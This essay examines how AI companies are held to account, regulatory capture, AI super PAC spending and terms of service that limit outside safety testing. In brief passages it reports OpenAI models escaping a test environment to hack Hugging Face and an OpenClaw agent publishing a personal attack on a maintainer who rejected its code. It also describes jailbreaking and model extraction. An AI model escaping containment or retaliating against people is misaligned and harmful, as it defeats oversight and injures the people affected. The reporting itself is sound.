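# Corporate capture and the accountability of companies that make AI products

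## What it means to hold an AI company to account

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable artificial intelligence models. Few people who use these models have their own copy. Most use hosted models, which run on a company's servers and can be reached only through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The same companies write the contracts for using their models and publish most of what the public knows about the models' safety.

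Accountability is about whether anyone outside an AI company can make it explain what it did, and what happens if the explanation is bad. A related concern is corporate capture, in which a company steers rules, regulators or research towards its own interest at the public's expense.

### A narrow definition

The word "accountability" is vague. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, compared it to a dustbin full of good intentions. He wanted a definition narrow enough for researchers to check whether accountability was present. Under his definition, accountability is a relation between an actor, meaning a person or organisation that has done something, and a forum, meaning a specific person or body such as a court, parliament, audit office or journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to the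 forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

Bovens argued that accountability requires the possibility of a sanction, even if none is imposed, because without that possibility the actor is merely handing over information. Other scholars thought that reporting and debate were enough. He deliberately chose the mild word "consequences" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but still get people redress. The forum doesn't have to impose the consequence itself. An audit office, for example, can expose waste, and parliament can then put pressure on the minister. Bovens had European Union officials in mind, but most of his definition also applies to actors that are not public bodies.

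People often use "accountability" when they mean transparency. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a long document on how it wants its models to behave, and its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document "a transparency and accountability tool". The Model Spec does provide transparency, since anyone can read it and point out where a model departs from it. But publication alone gives readers no power to make OpenAI answer, and OpenAI faces no consequence if it stays silent. Bovens treats this kind of openness as necessary for accountability but distinct from it.

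Responsibility and liability both differ from accountability. An engineer who switches off a safety filter by mistake is responsible for what happens next, even if nobody asks her about it. Liability is a legal duty to remedy a harm, usually by paying money. A company can pay a family to settle a lawsuit over a dangerous answer from its AI product and never explain how the answer came about.

In a later article, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguished accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. A company that calls itself accountable may well mean that it has the virtue, and may well be right, whether or not the mechanism exists.

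### How a hosted model reaches its user

Suppose an airline builds a chatbot for its website. A developer, say Anthropic, trained the model behind it, and a hosting company, say Amazon Web Services, runs that model. A passenger types a question.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, describes how businesses can customise the model within bounds set by Anthropic, and how users can adjust it within the bounds the business sets. OpenAI has a similar ranking of instructions, which it calls the chain of command. A business does most of its customising through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's messages. Anthropic gives the example of an airline that tells the model not to discuss the weather, even if a customer asks. The airline has a decent reason, since it does not want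 to seem to be predicting delays, but the passenger may never see the instruction.

*Position is Power* (2025), a study of bias in system prompts, notes that every organisation in an AI product's supply chain can add its own prompt, often without the knowledge of the businesses and users further down. Anthropic publishes its system prompts, but Lawfare reports that other labs keep theirs private.

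Even the developer cannot see everything that happens on Bedrock, Amazon's hosting service. AWS's *Data protection* page explains that Amazon copies the developer's software into accounts that only Amazon's team operates, so the developer has no access there to logs, prompts or answers.

The developer can still set terms for data it cannot see. According to AWS's *Data retention* page, a business that wants Claude Fable 5 or its successors 5.1 and 5.2 must let AWS keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days and have people review them, because Anthropic, the developer, requires such review as a condition of access. AWS does not pass the material on to Anthropic. A business that refuses gets an error message unless it has an exemption. AWS keeps nothing for the older Claude Opus 4.8. Customers have good privacy reasons to want that, but under either arrangement an investigator who arrives six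 weeks after a bad answer should expect to find no copy at AWS and has to hope that the airline kept one.

| Who | Can change | Can see | Often cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model itself and the limits on every customer | Its training records and internal tests | Conversations on another company's cloud |
| Hosting company | Servers, access settings, record-keeping | Conversations, where the retention rules allow | The developer's training and testing records |
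| Business | Its system prompt, added data and filters | Its own instructions and its customers' chats | The model's internals, other parties' prompts |
| End user | The request, and any settings left open | The answer | Nearly everything behind the answer |

Neumann and Singh (2026) say in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each party typically sees and controls only the parts it manages, and usually nobody sees the whole. The roles also overlap. OpenAI, for example, trains models, sells access to them and runs ChatGPT. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to chart who supplies whom across the industry, using more than 13,000 public documents to draw links among about 9,700 organisations. They warn that the map is incomplete because public documents leave out private deals.

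A safety engineer can buy a kettle in a shop without telling the manufacturer, take it apart, and boil it dry fifty times. If it catches fire, she can keep it and show it to a judge a year later, unchanged. With a hosted AI model, she can only send text and read the reply, through an account that the company can close. Afterwards she has only a transcript, and the company may have changed the model without telling anyone, known as a silent update.

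The contrast has exceptions. Many purchased products now contain locked software, and some developers release their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, for anyone to download and examine. Neumann and Singh agree that open weights help an auditor, but add that the filters, prompts and other components around an open model can remain closed, so an auditor may understand the model and still not know why the product behaved as it did.

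### What the company writes

Outsiders therefore rely on documents, and the company writes the main ones. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, covering its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic promises to be open, in its system cards and elsewhere, about where Claude's behaviour departs from what the company intended. Developers also publish safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them.

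The terms of service and their usage policies are the contract a user has to accept. This contract also shifts responsibility between the parties. For example, businesses that accept Anthropic's usage policies take on responsibility for appropriate use of Claude on their own platforms.

### The central argument

With those pieces in place, the case for worrying about AI companies is fairly short:

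1. An outside body can hold a company to account only if it has information about what the company did, permission to test the product, a standard to judge by, and a consequence that it can impose or set in motion.
2. With a hosted model, the company controls much of each.
3. So outside accountability is weak, unless something else supplies what the company holds back.

Most of the first premise is ordinary political theory. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, by Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, describes accountability as a right to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they have met them, and impose sanctions if they have not. The premise adds permission to test because a company controls access to a product that runs on its servers, whereas anyone who has a kettle can test it. A forum can sometimes do without permission. A researcher can test anyway and risk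 losing the account, and a court can order a company to produce records. But somebody has to grant the permission or override its absence.

As for the second premise, the developer holds the training records and internal test results, and largely decides what goes into the system card. It drafts the contract that sets which tests a user may run and that may limit what an injured customer can recover. The standard it is held to is often its own safety framework, although state AI laws have begun to add public requirements. The developer therefore controls much, but not all, of what accountability requires, since no company writes the criminal law or appoints the judge. Still, one missing condition can be enough to prevent accountability. For example, a reporter with leaked documents has no power to fine the company, and a judge with that power may never see the evidence.

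None of this requires bad motives, and critics partly accept companies' reasons for secrecy. Neumann and Singh, who want much more auditing, concede that publishing safety-related system prompts could help attackers write requests that bypass those prompts.

### What might fill the gap

The weight of the argument falls on that "unless", and there are several candidates.

Competition is the obvious way to hold an AI company to account. *The Concept of Accountability* states that markets hold firms and their leaders accountable for performance in their own way. An airline that dislikes one model can try another, and *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, describes large business customers as having real influence over model providers. It also describes developers who make switching expensive by bundling tools with their models. It is unclear whether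 customers learn enough about safety to base their choices on it, or whether they would do so if the risk fell on other people.

Bovens counts bad publicity as a consequence of being held to account. His example is Edith Cresson, a European commissioner whose public image and career were ruined after allegations of nepotism. Bad publicity can damage an AI company's reputation too. It is less clear where reporters get their facts when the company holds most of them, and whether a company loses many users after a scandal if its product is among the best available.

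Courts seem stronger in principle. Bovens calls legal accountability the least ambiguous kind, since judges work from detailed standards. A court can also compel a company to disclose information it would rather keep private. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats California's case against the OpenAI Foundation as a test of whether laws made for human conduct can deal, after the event, with what AI models and agents do. But Sonia Katyal's 2019 law review article, *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes proprietary algorithms as resistant to discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side demands the other's records. It is therefore unclear whether an injured user could get enough evidence to prove a claim.

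Companies also have their own interest in safety, and the practical test of it is what they do when safety means losing money or time. Katyal thought legislators were so reluctant to act that reformers should also look to codes of conduct, impact statements and whistleblower protection within the industry. Anthropic says it builds AI because it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. A founding member of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, argues in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* that internal safeguards often fall short and governments often overreach, and calls for a layer of accountability independent of both.

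### Too many hands

A second explanation for weak accountability is that so many people contribute to an outcome that an outsider cannot work out who should answer for it. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. It puts less weight on any one company's control than the first explanation does.

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) develops this for AI. It draws on a review of 15 papers and a reanalysis of interviews with 27 AI professionals to identify 20 conditions that undermine accountability, grouped into nine categories. It argues that some arrangements contain nobody who could fill the answering role, so no amount of effort within them will help and the arrangements themselves have to change. How much they have to change varies, since a firm can fix confusion among its own teams by naming a responsible person, but nobody can make software experience punishment.

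For a hosted model, diffusion between organisations is the condition that matters most. Each boundary between companies brings its own trade secrets and gaps in the paperwork, as well as a chance to blame the next company. One engineer in the interviews compared this to Boeing blaming a supplier. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that a supplier may not know it has created a risk, or that the risk may come from two companies' components interacting. Neumann and Singh imagine an employee who tells a workplace chatbot that she feels overwhelmed. A database fetches her messages about deadlines, another firm's classifier labels the case a crisis, and a language model writes a reply suited to a crisis. Each part does roughly its job, but the company ends up with a formal report about a passing bad mood.

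Unaccountability can arise without anyone intending it, but Nguyen and colleagues say it is sometimes deliberate, as when a company uses disclaimers to shift blame. It can also be unconscious, as when people defer to a machine, or a default, as when staff have never heard of the standards that apply to them. Because market power is one of their 20 conditions, and they describe commercial secrecy as something companies actively maintain, the dispersal explanation partly includes the control explanation.

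Nguyen and colleagues apply their 20 conditions to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent (software that carries out long tasks with little supervision). In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer turned it down, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. For more than a week, nobody could identify the person running the agent. The researchers found 17 of the 20 conditions in this case. They acknowledge that they picked the most autonomous publicly documented system, which may have raised the count.

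Unlike OpenClaw, hosted products such as ChatGPT and Claude have an identifiable company behind them. Bovens describes how courts deal with many hands inside a single organisation by treating the organisation as the actor and leaving it to sort out its own staff. That works for OpenAI, but less well for a chain of four companies, each with a contract that assigns responsibility to another. For chains, *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that whoever controls a failed layer be liable for it, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes also weighing what each party knew and could have prevented.

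The two explanations call for different remedies, and cases can help to tell them apart. OpenAI both develops the model behind ChatGPT and runs the app. If accountability fails there, the company's control over information and testing is a more likely main reason than the spread of responsibility across organisations. If failures occur mostly in products that pass through a long chain of organisations, forcing one developer to disclose more would help little, and lawmakers would do better to decide in advance who is responsible for which part.

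## What counts as corporate capture

Lawmakers and regulators would have to impose both kinds of remedy, more disclosure and a clearer division of responsibility. That is a problem if the companies also shape their decisions. Critics of the AI industry apply the word "capture" to anything from bribery to a private meeting with an official.

### Definitions

The economist George Stigler set out the classic version of this idea in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He wrote that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and it operates mainly for their benefit. The firms he had in mind often wanted more regulation. For example, a haulage company that already has a licence benefits when the state makes new licences hard to get, because newcomers then can't undercut its prices.

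Daniel Carpenter and David Moss defined capture differently in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). On their account, an industry captures regulation when it intentionally and repeatedly acts to turn the rules or their enforcement away from the public interest and towards its own. A rule that merely happens to suit an industry does not count. Capture can produce weak rules as well as strict ones, which matters for AI because many of the disputes are about whether to have rules at all.

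In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) adapted Carpenter's work to AI and defined regulatory capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to say what the public interest was, and show that the policy departed from it and that industry influence caused the departure.

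Looser definitions leave some of this out. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper on technology regulation, cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines capture as the process by which special interests "affect state intervention in any of its forms". That definition is broad enough to include a nurses' union winning a law on safe staffing.

The Minerals Management Service, which used to regulate offshore drilling in the United States, is a common example of capture in the stricter sense. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, it let BP and dozens of other companies drill in the Gulf of Mexico without the legally required permits for assessing threats to endangered species. Staff scientists said that when they found a high risk of an accident, the agency overruled and altered their reports. This case is clearer than most in AI because Congress had already written the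 public interest into law and the missing permits were on record, so only the cause was open to dispute.

### What capture is not

Lobbying is an attempt to influence policy. It isn't capture if it fails or if it leads to a policy that is good for the public. A policy failure that no company helped cause isn't capture either.

Sharing expertise is harder to classify, because regulators need to know how AI models work and the people who know best often work for the companies. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They mixed points that suited the exchange with useful information about cybercrime that legislators would have missed if they had refused to listen.

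Agreement between a company and a regulator is weak evidence of capture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) repeats Carpenter's point that a rule can match a group's preferences without that group having captured the regulator. For example, an aircraft maker and an aviation regulator both want to prevent crashes.

Even with these cases set aside, the public interest in AI is hard to define. Wei and colleagues asked experts in 17 interviews what goals AI regulation should have and got 14 different answers. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews, but some experts wanted innovation, competitiveness, legal certainty or more power for communities. A law that delayed every new model by three months for testing might help prevent harm but hinder innovation.

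It is harder still to show that a company's influence caused a policy outcome. US federal agencies generally have to invite public comments on a proposed rule, which gives researchers a written record of who asked for what. Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 federal rules by a researcher named Love, who found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, especially comments from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies wanting a record that will stand up in court. An agency may therefore cite Google's comments many times without adopting any of the changes Google requested.

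Tran and colleagues looked for information capture, in which companies gain control of a decision by supplying large amounts of technical material. They collected 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and extracted the evidence that each comment cited. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters did, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. This is decent evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with cited material. It is much weaker evidence about corporate influence in general, since a company that can get a private meeting doesn't need to cite evidence in a public comment.

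### Counting capture in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to catalogue capture by AI companies. In the paper, "Big AI" means the handful of companies that build and deploy large AI models, including OpenAI and Anthropic as well as older companies such as Microsoft and Meta. The project's web page briefly defines corporate capture as a process by which regulation and public bodies come to serve corporations rather than people.

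Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news reports on AI regulation. They used those discussions and earlier research on tobacco, oil and drug companies to list 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories.

| Category | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, private meetings, political contributions |
| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Officials taking jobs in companies they oversaw, or owning a stake in them |
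| Market influence | 4 | Companies setting standards without other affected groups |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Disregarding laws, misreading them, retaliating against whistleblowers |
| Epistemic and discourse influence | 10 | Hype, playing down harms, funding research, governments repeating industry's framing |

The researchers then applied the list to 100 news articles. They used the first 25 to check that the list worked. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around four events: the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations on the European Union's AI Act. Two researchers labelled each article separately, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on final labels.

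The articles contained 249 instances of the 27 mechanisms, 79 in the first group and 170 in the Reuters group. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, had none. The most frequent category was epistemic and discourse influence, meaning attempts to shape what people know and how they talk about AI. Elusion of law came next, and mostly involved disregarding antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour laws or interpreting them contentiously.

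In 49 of the articles, the team also found arguments that people used to justify capture. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15). Appeals to the national interest, such as warnings about falling behind in an AI race, came third, ahead of appeals to competitiveness (12).

The 249 is easy to misread because of how the articles were chosen. Birhane and colleagues drew the 25 checking articles at random, but from a larger set that the experts had compiled because its articles concerned regulation and capture. This choice shows in the results, where lobbying appeared in 40% of the checking articles and 3% of the Reuters ones, and officials moving between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%. The Reuters sample has a milder version of the same problem because the researchers kept only headlines containing certain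 words. One was "antitrust", which probably let in more stories about alleged lawbreaking.

Agreement between the two labellers was also low. Before discussion, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had at least one in common for another 44. For the remaining 35, they had none in common, even though they belonged to the same team and used the same definitions. Exact matches are hard to achieve when there are 27 labels and an article can have several, and it is normal to settle disagreements through discussion. In one case, a labeller marked a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of government. The team later limited that label to explicit threats and dropped it from the article.

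Many of the 249 would also fail the stricter definition. A company that breaks a privacy law has captured the regulator only if its influence is the reason the regulator lets it off. Birhane and colleagues reply that repeated violations call enforcement into question, and that companies may end up operating outside the law in practice. But that can happen without capture. A grantmaker told Wei and colleagues that technology companies had sometimes broken old rules for ten years, in areas such as housing advertisements, because enforcers did not understand the technology and lacked the capacity to act.

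The team does not claim to measure how much capture occurs, or to show that any of the mechanisms changed a rule, yet the paper urges policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. It may well be one, but a count of labels in 100 selected articles can't establish that. The list of mechanisms is more useful than the count, because it gives a journalist or a parliamentary committee 27 specific things to look for.

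### Asking people who work on AI policy

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, none of whom worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

Agenda-setting, or steering which problems policymakers think about, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, which includes lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13, and influence through academia in 10. The former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight over technical details, and that arguing with them on those terms was like arguing with the military about its own statistics.

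Lobbying was nearly absent from the Reuters stories in the news study, while most of the interviewees thought advocacy was among the main channels. The most likely reason is that reporters rarely see private meetings. Interviews can cover these meetings, but they rely on what 17 sets of people remember and believe.

Most of the interviewees did not think that companies had captured US AI policy, although many worried about how much influence the industry had. Wei and colleagues warned against declaring the policy captured while the debate was still going on. These views describe an earlier period, before California or New York had passed a law on the most advanced models, but the interviewees' fears are still relevant. Most worried about weak regulation or none at all, and only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, which was Stigler's concern.

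Europe had AI rules sooner, and interviewees described attempts to weaken the AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and by raising the amount of computing power above which a model would count as advanced. Two mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, who joined Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the Act, is a better candidate for capture than most. According to Birhane and colleagues, industry took part in the drafting and each stage diluted the code, until protections for human rights became optional. The public interest is fairly clear, because the Act lists the protection of fundamental rights among its purposes, and optional protections seem to depart from it. It is less clear that companies caused the change. Others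 who wanted a shorter code may also have taken part, and participation alone doesn't show whose objections made the protections optional. Comparing successive drafts with each company's written requests would provide better evidence.

### OpenAI and the California law

In September 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, a law that requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The month before, OpenAI's *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* (2025) had asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the EU's Code of Practice, as OpenAI had. If companies did weaken the European code, this arrangement would have weakened California's requirements too.

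People disagree about whether OpenAI's letter amounted to opposition to SB 53. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI lobbied against the bill. *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* (Diario TI, 2026) notes that the letter never names SB 53, and describes a change of emphasis rather than opposition. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, by the critical newsletter writer nomadsvagabonds, reads the letter as a bid to bypass the bill. The letter did oppose part of the bill, because it asked the governor to accept other agreements in place of state requirements weeks before he signed those requirements. But the last reading goes too far if it means that OpenAI wanted no rules.

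OpenAI had more openly opposed SB 1047, an earlier and more ambitious bill, in 2024. Newsom vetoed that bill, and a California State Assembly analysis later described SB 53 as much narrower and very light-touch. Industry opposition followed by a veto and a weaker law could result from either capture or ordinary political compromise. Members of Congress had also urged a veto, and Newsom asked a group of experts to work out a policy before the legislature tried again.

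In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. It wanted the law to require developers to have stronger cybersecurity throughout development and to monitor new models for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, during training and testing. A month earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

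Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the request could create a moat, a regulatory barrier that protects established companies from newer ones. OpenAI had itself argued in 2025 that early-stage teams often cannot absorb compliance costs that large firms can. However, SB 53's requirement to publish a safety framework applies to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so the new rules would affect start-ups only if California extended them to smaller firms. They would more immediately affect OpenAI's large rivals. OpenAI had already paid for better safeguards, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a law could make those rivals pay for them too. Two years earlier, the former congressional staffer had told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what it already does.

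None of this makes the request corporate capture. If models in training can break into other companies' computers, a duty to monitor them is probably good for the public, even if OpenAI also profits. Kimura thought that both the advantage to OpenAI and the need for protection could be real. The timing suggests that the incident changed either OpenAI's view of the risk or its political position, but we can't tell which from a public statement. A better test will be whether OpenAI supports a stricter rule that would burden it more than its competitors.

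### Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 and raised more than $140 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI. It supports light federal regulation of AI in place of separate state laws. A rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules and has received money from Anthropic.

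Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-sponsored the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and he lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. The loss looks like a warning to other politicians, though the spending may not have caused it. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* (2026) notes that groups on the other side spent well over twice as much supporting him. His opponent, Micah Lasher, was the favourite from the start, with endorsements from the retiring congressman and the governor and at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg. WKAR's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) suggests that the advertising mainly made Bores better known. After winning, Lasher said he would take no cues from either AI company.

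NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports the figures below from the general election in November.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races still uncalled | 10 |

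Leading the Future had a far higher win rate, but many of its candidates were in safe seats and had little record on AI. A fund that backed only popular incumbents could win every race without changing any result. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* (2026) relays WIRED's finding that most of Leading the Future's candidates in competitive races lost. One of those who lost was Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, on whom the network spent more than $4.1 million, according to NDTV Profit.

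Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported in late October that AI super PACs were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. Brockman had withdrawn a second planned donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, found that both networks had largely stopped supporting candidates directly in general elections. How much AI mattered to voters is uncertain. Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (2026) mentions a poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote, but more people said the same of corruption or the cost of living.

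Winning candidates don't always do what their backers want. The network spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI regulations that the network's funders opposed.

The record shows a large attempt at influence and some access to the people who won. Showing capture would require evidence that the money helped bring about a decision by Congress that was bad for the public. Such evidence is still worth looking for because, as NDTV Profit points out, stopping a federal bill is much easier than passing one, which requires getting it through both chambers and avoiding a veto. A few grateful senators could be enough to stop a bill. A legislator who saw $8 million go into the campaign against Bores might also decide not to write an AI bill, and election results would not show that decision.

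### When the state overrides the company

The government can also pressure a company. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one.

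Anthropic had not captured the Pentagon, but it is less obvious where the public interest lay. People who think elected governments should decide how to use weapons will be glad that a supplier could not dictate terms, while those who fear mass surveillance will think that the public lost a safeguard and that it mattered little whether it came from a company or a statute.

### Is the word overused?

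A company's position on a bill can't be evidence of corporate capture if every position it could take would count as evidence. Critics say an AI company is trying to capture the legislature when it opposes a bill, and that it wants protection from competitors when it supports one. OpenAI has faced both accusations over the same law.

The industry also often loses. In 2025 much of it backed a plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and the Senate rejected the plan 99 to 1, as Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* (2025) records. The industry doesn't have a single interest either, as the two rival political networks show. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, adds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers to competition in recent decades.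 It expects many other groups, including lawyers, universities and media companies, to press a regulator for protection from AI, though people who talk about capture seldom have such groups in mind.

Companies also use the accusation of capture themselves. Wei and colleagues doubted the sincerity of some corporate warnings about capture, including several from Andreessen Horowitz, because the warnings seemed to serve the companies making them. A post titled *Reverse regulatory capture* describes how an industry that dislikes a proposed regulator complains that someone will capture it. If the public comes to think that every regulator can be captured, the companies that want no regulator benefit.

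Defenders of the term can concede most of this and still make a strong case that AI policy is prone to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* explains that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. AI has all of these features. Policymakers who know they don't understand AI seek advice from people who do, many of whom work for the companies. The same paper uses this to warn against hasty regulation, so the argument isn't limited to one political side.

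The industry's defeats are also weak evidence against capture. A company can lose a vote 99 to 1 and still get the definition of an advanced model that it wants, which far fewer people will read. OpenAI's backers and Anthropic are split, but NDTV Profit describes both of their networks as unabashed promoters of AI, funded largely by technology money. When the two best-funded sides of a debate both want AI companies to prosper, voters who would rather not have the technology at all may have nobody paying to advertise their view.

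The reply's most serious point is that proving influence caused a bad policy requires records of private meetings and of what the company knew about its product, and the company holds many of these records. If critics may speak of capture only after they have proved it, the companies that are best at keeping secrets will seem the least guilty of it. When capture prevents a law from being written, there may be no document that shows it.

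This is a good reason to investigate without full proof, but not to announce the result beforehand. When the cause is unknown, "influence" is an adequate word. On the evidence so far, it fits Leading the Future and OpenAI's letters better than "capture" does, while the European code is close enough to capture to deserve a proper inquiry.

Some precautions make sense whichever word is right, just as a town can require its councillors to declare their shareholdings without first proving that one of them is corrupt. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise inside government, stricter transparency and ethics rules, and better access to policymakers for civil society. Birhane and colleagues want people who help make rules to declare their conflicts of interest.

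## Terms of service that restrict outside testing

An AI company can decide who examines its product, even if it has no influence over legislators, because it writes the terms of service. Researchers who want to test ChatGPT or Claude have to accept the same terms as any other user. Companies wrote those terms mainly to stop fraudsters, hackers and rivals, but a good safety test often looks a lot like what a hacker or a rival would do.

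OpenAI and Anthropic each have one contract for people who use their apps and another for businesses that use the API. A researcher may fall under either, depending on how she accesses the model.

### What the clauses forbid

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbids users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". Anthropic's *Usage Policy* contains a similar ban and gives the example of jailbreaking, or wording a request so that the model gives an answer its developer wanted it to refuse. OpenAI's ban lets it close the account of someone who is trying to get ChatGPT to write ransomware, but it also covers a researcher who tries the same thing to find out whether it can be done.

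Anthropic's ban applies only to people who act "without prior authorization from Anthropic", so a researcher can ask for permission, but the company then decides who may test its own product. Anthropic also exempts some security research from its rules on hacking if the researcher owns the system she is testing or has the owner's permission. This helps someone who uses Claude to look for security flaws in her employer's website, but does little for someone who wants to test Claude itself, because Anthropic owns Claude.

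OpenAI restricts reverse engineering, which means working out how a product is built by studying it from outside. It forbids users to try to "discover the source code or underlying components" of its services, and its *Business Terms* mention "model extraction or stealing attacks", in which someone tries to copy a model by sending it large numbers of queries. Training a model is expensive, so it is reasonable for OpenAI to want protection from copying. But suppose ChatGPT won't answer a question about the safe dose of a drug. The model may have declined, a separate filter may have blocked the question, or the app may have cut off the reply. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) mentions that outside testers commonly have difficulty telling such causes apart. A researcher who probes ChatGPT to find out which of these happened is arguably trying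 to discover an underlying component.

OpenAI's consumer terms forbid extracting answers "automatically or programmatically", and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) generally forbid bots unless they connect through the API. These rules keep out spammers and scrapers, but they also mean that a researcher with 10,000 questions has to use the API, which may not behave like the app the public uses.

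Other clauses are aimed at rivals. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover the API, forbid customers to use Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". OpenAI's *Services Agreement* has a similar rule, subject to a "Permitted Exception". The main worry is distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of another company's model and so gets some of that company's work cheaply. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, Anthropic objects to customers using its investment to build direct competitors.

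Anthropic's usage policy goes further than its commercial contract because it forbids using Claude's answers to train any AI model without authorisation, even one that doesn't compete with Claude. For example, a PhD student would need Anthropic's permission to train a tiny model on Claude's answers to study how unwanted behaviours pass from one model to another.

### Does a ban on competing also ban benchmarking?

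A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers score different models. Cohere, a Canadian developer, forbids people to use its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". A company might want this rule because a rival could pick the tasks on which Cohere's model does worst and present the result as a fair comparison. But the rule also prevents fair comparisons by people who have no commercial interest in the result.

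In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) checked the terms of nine developers and found that six had clauses that restrict or could restrict benchmarking. Only Cohere's clause mentions benchmarking. The other five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) have clauses about competing products that they could interpret broadly enough to cover it.

The word "could" matters because the count treats both kinds of clause alike, so it does not show that six of the nine companies ban benchmarking. Few people reading Anthropic's clause would consider a university's league table a competing product, and outside groups regularly publish scores for Claude and ChatGPT.

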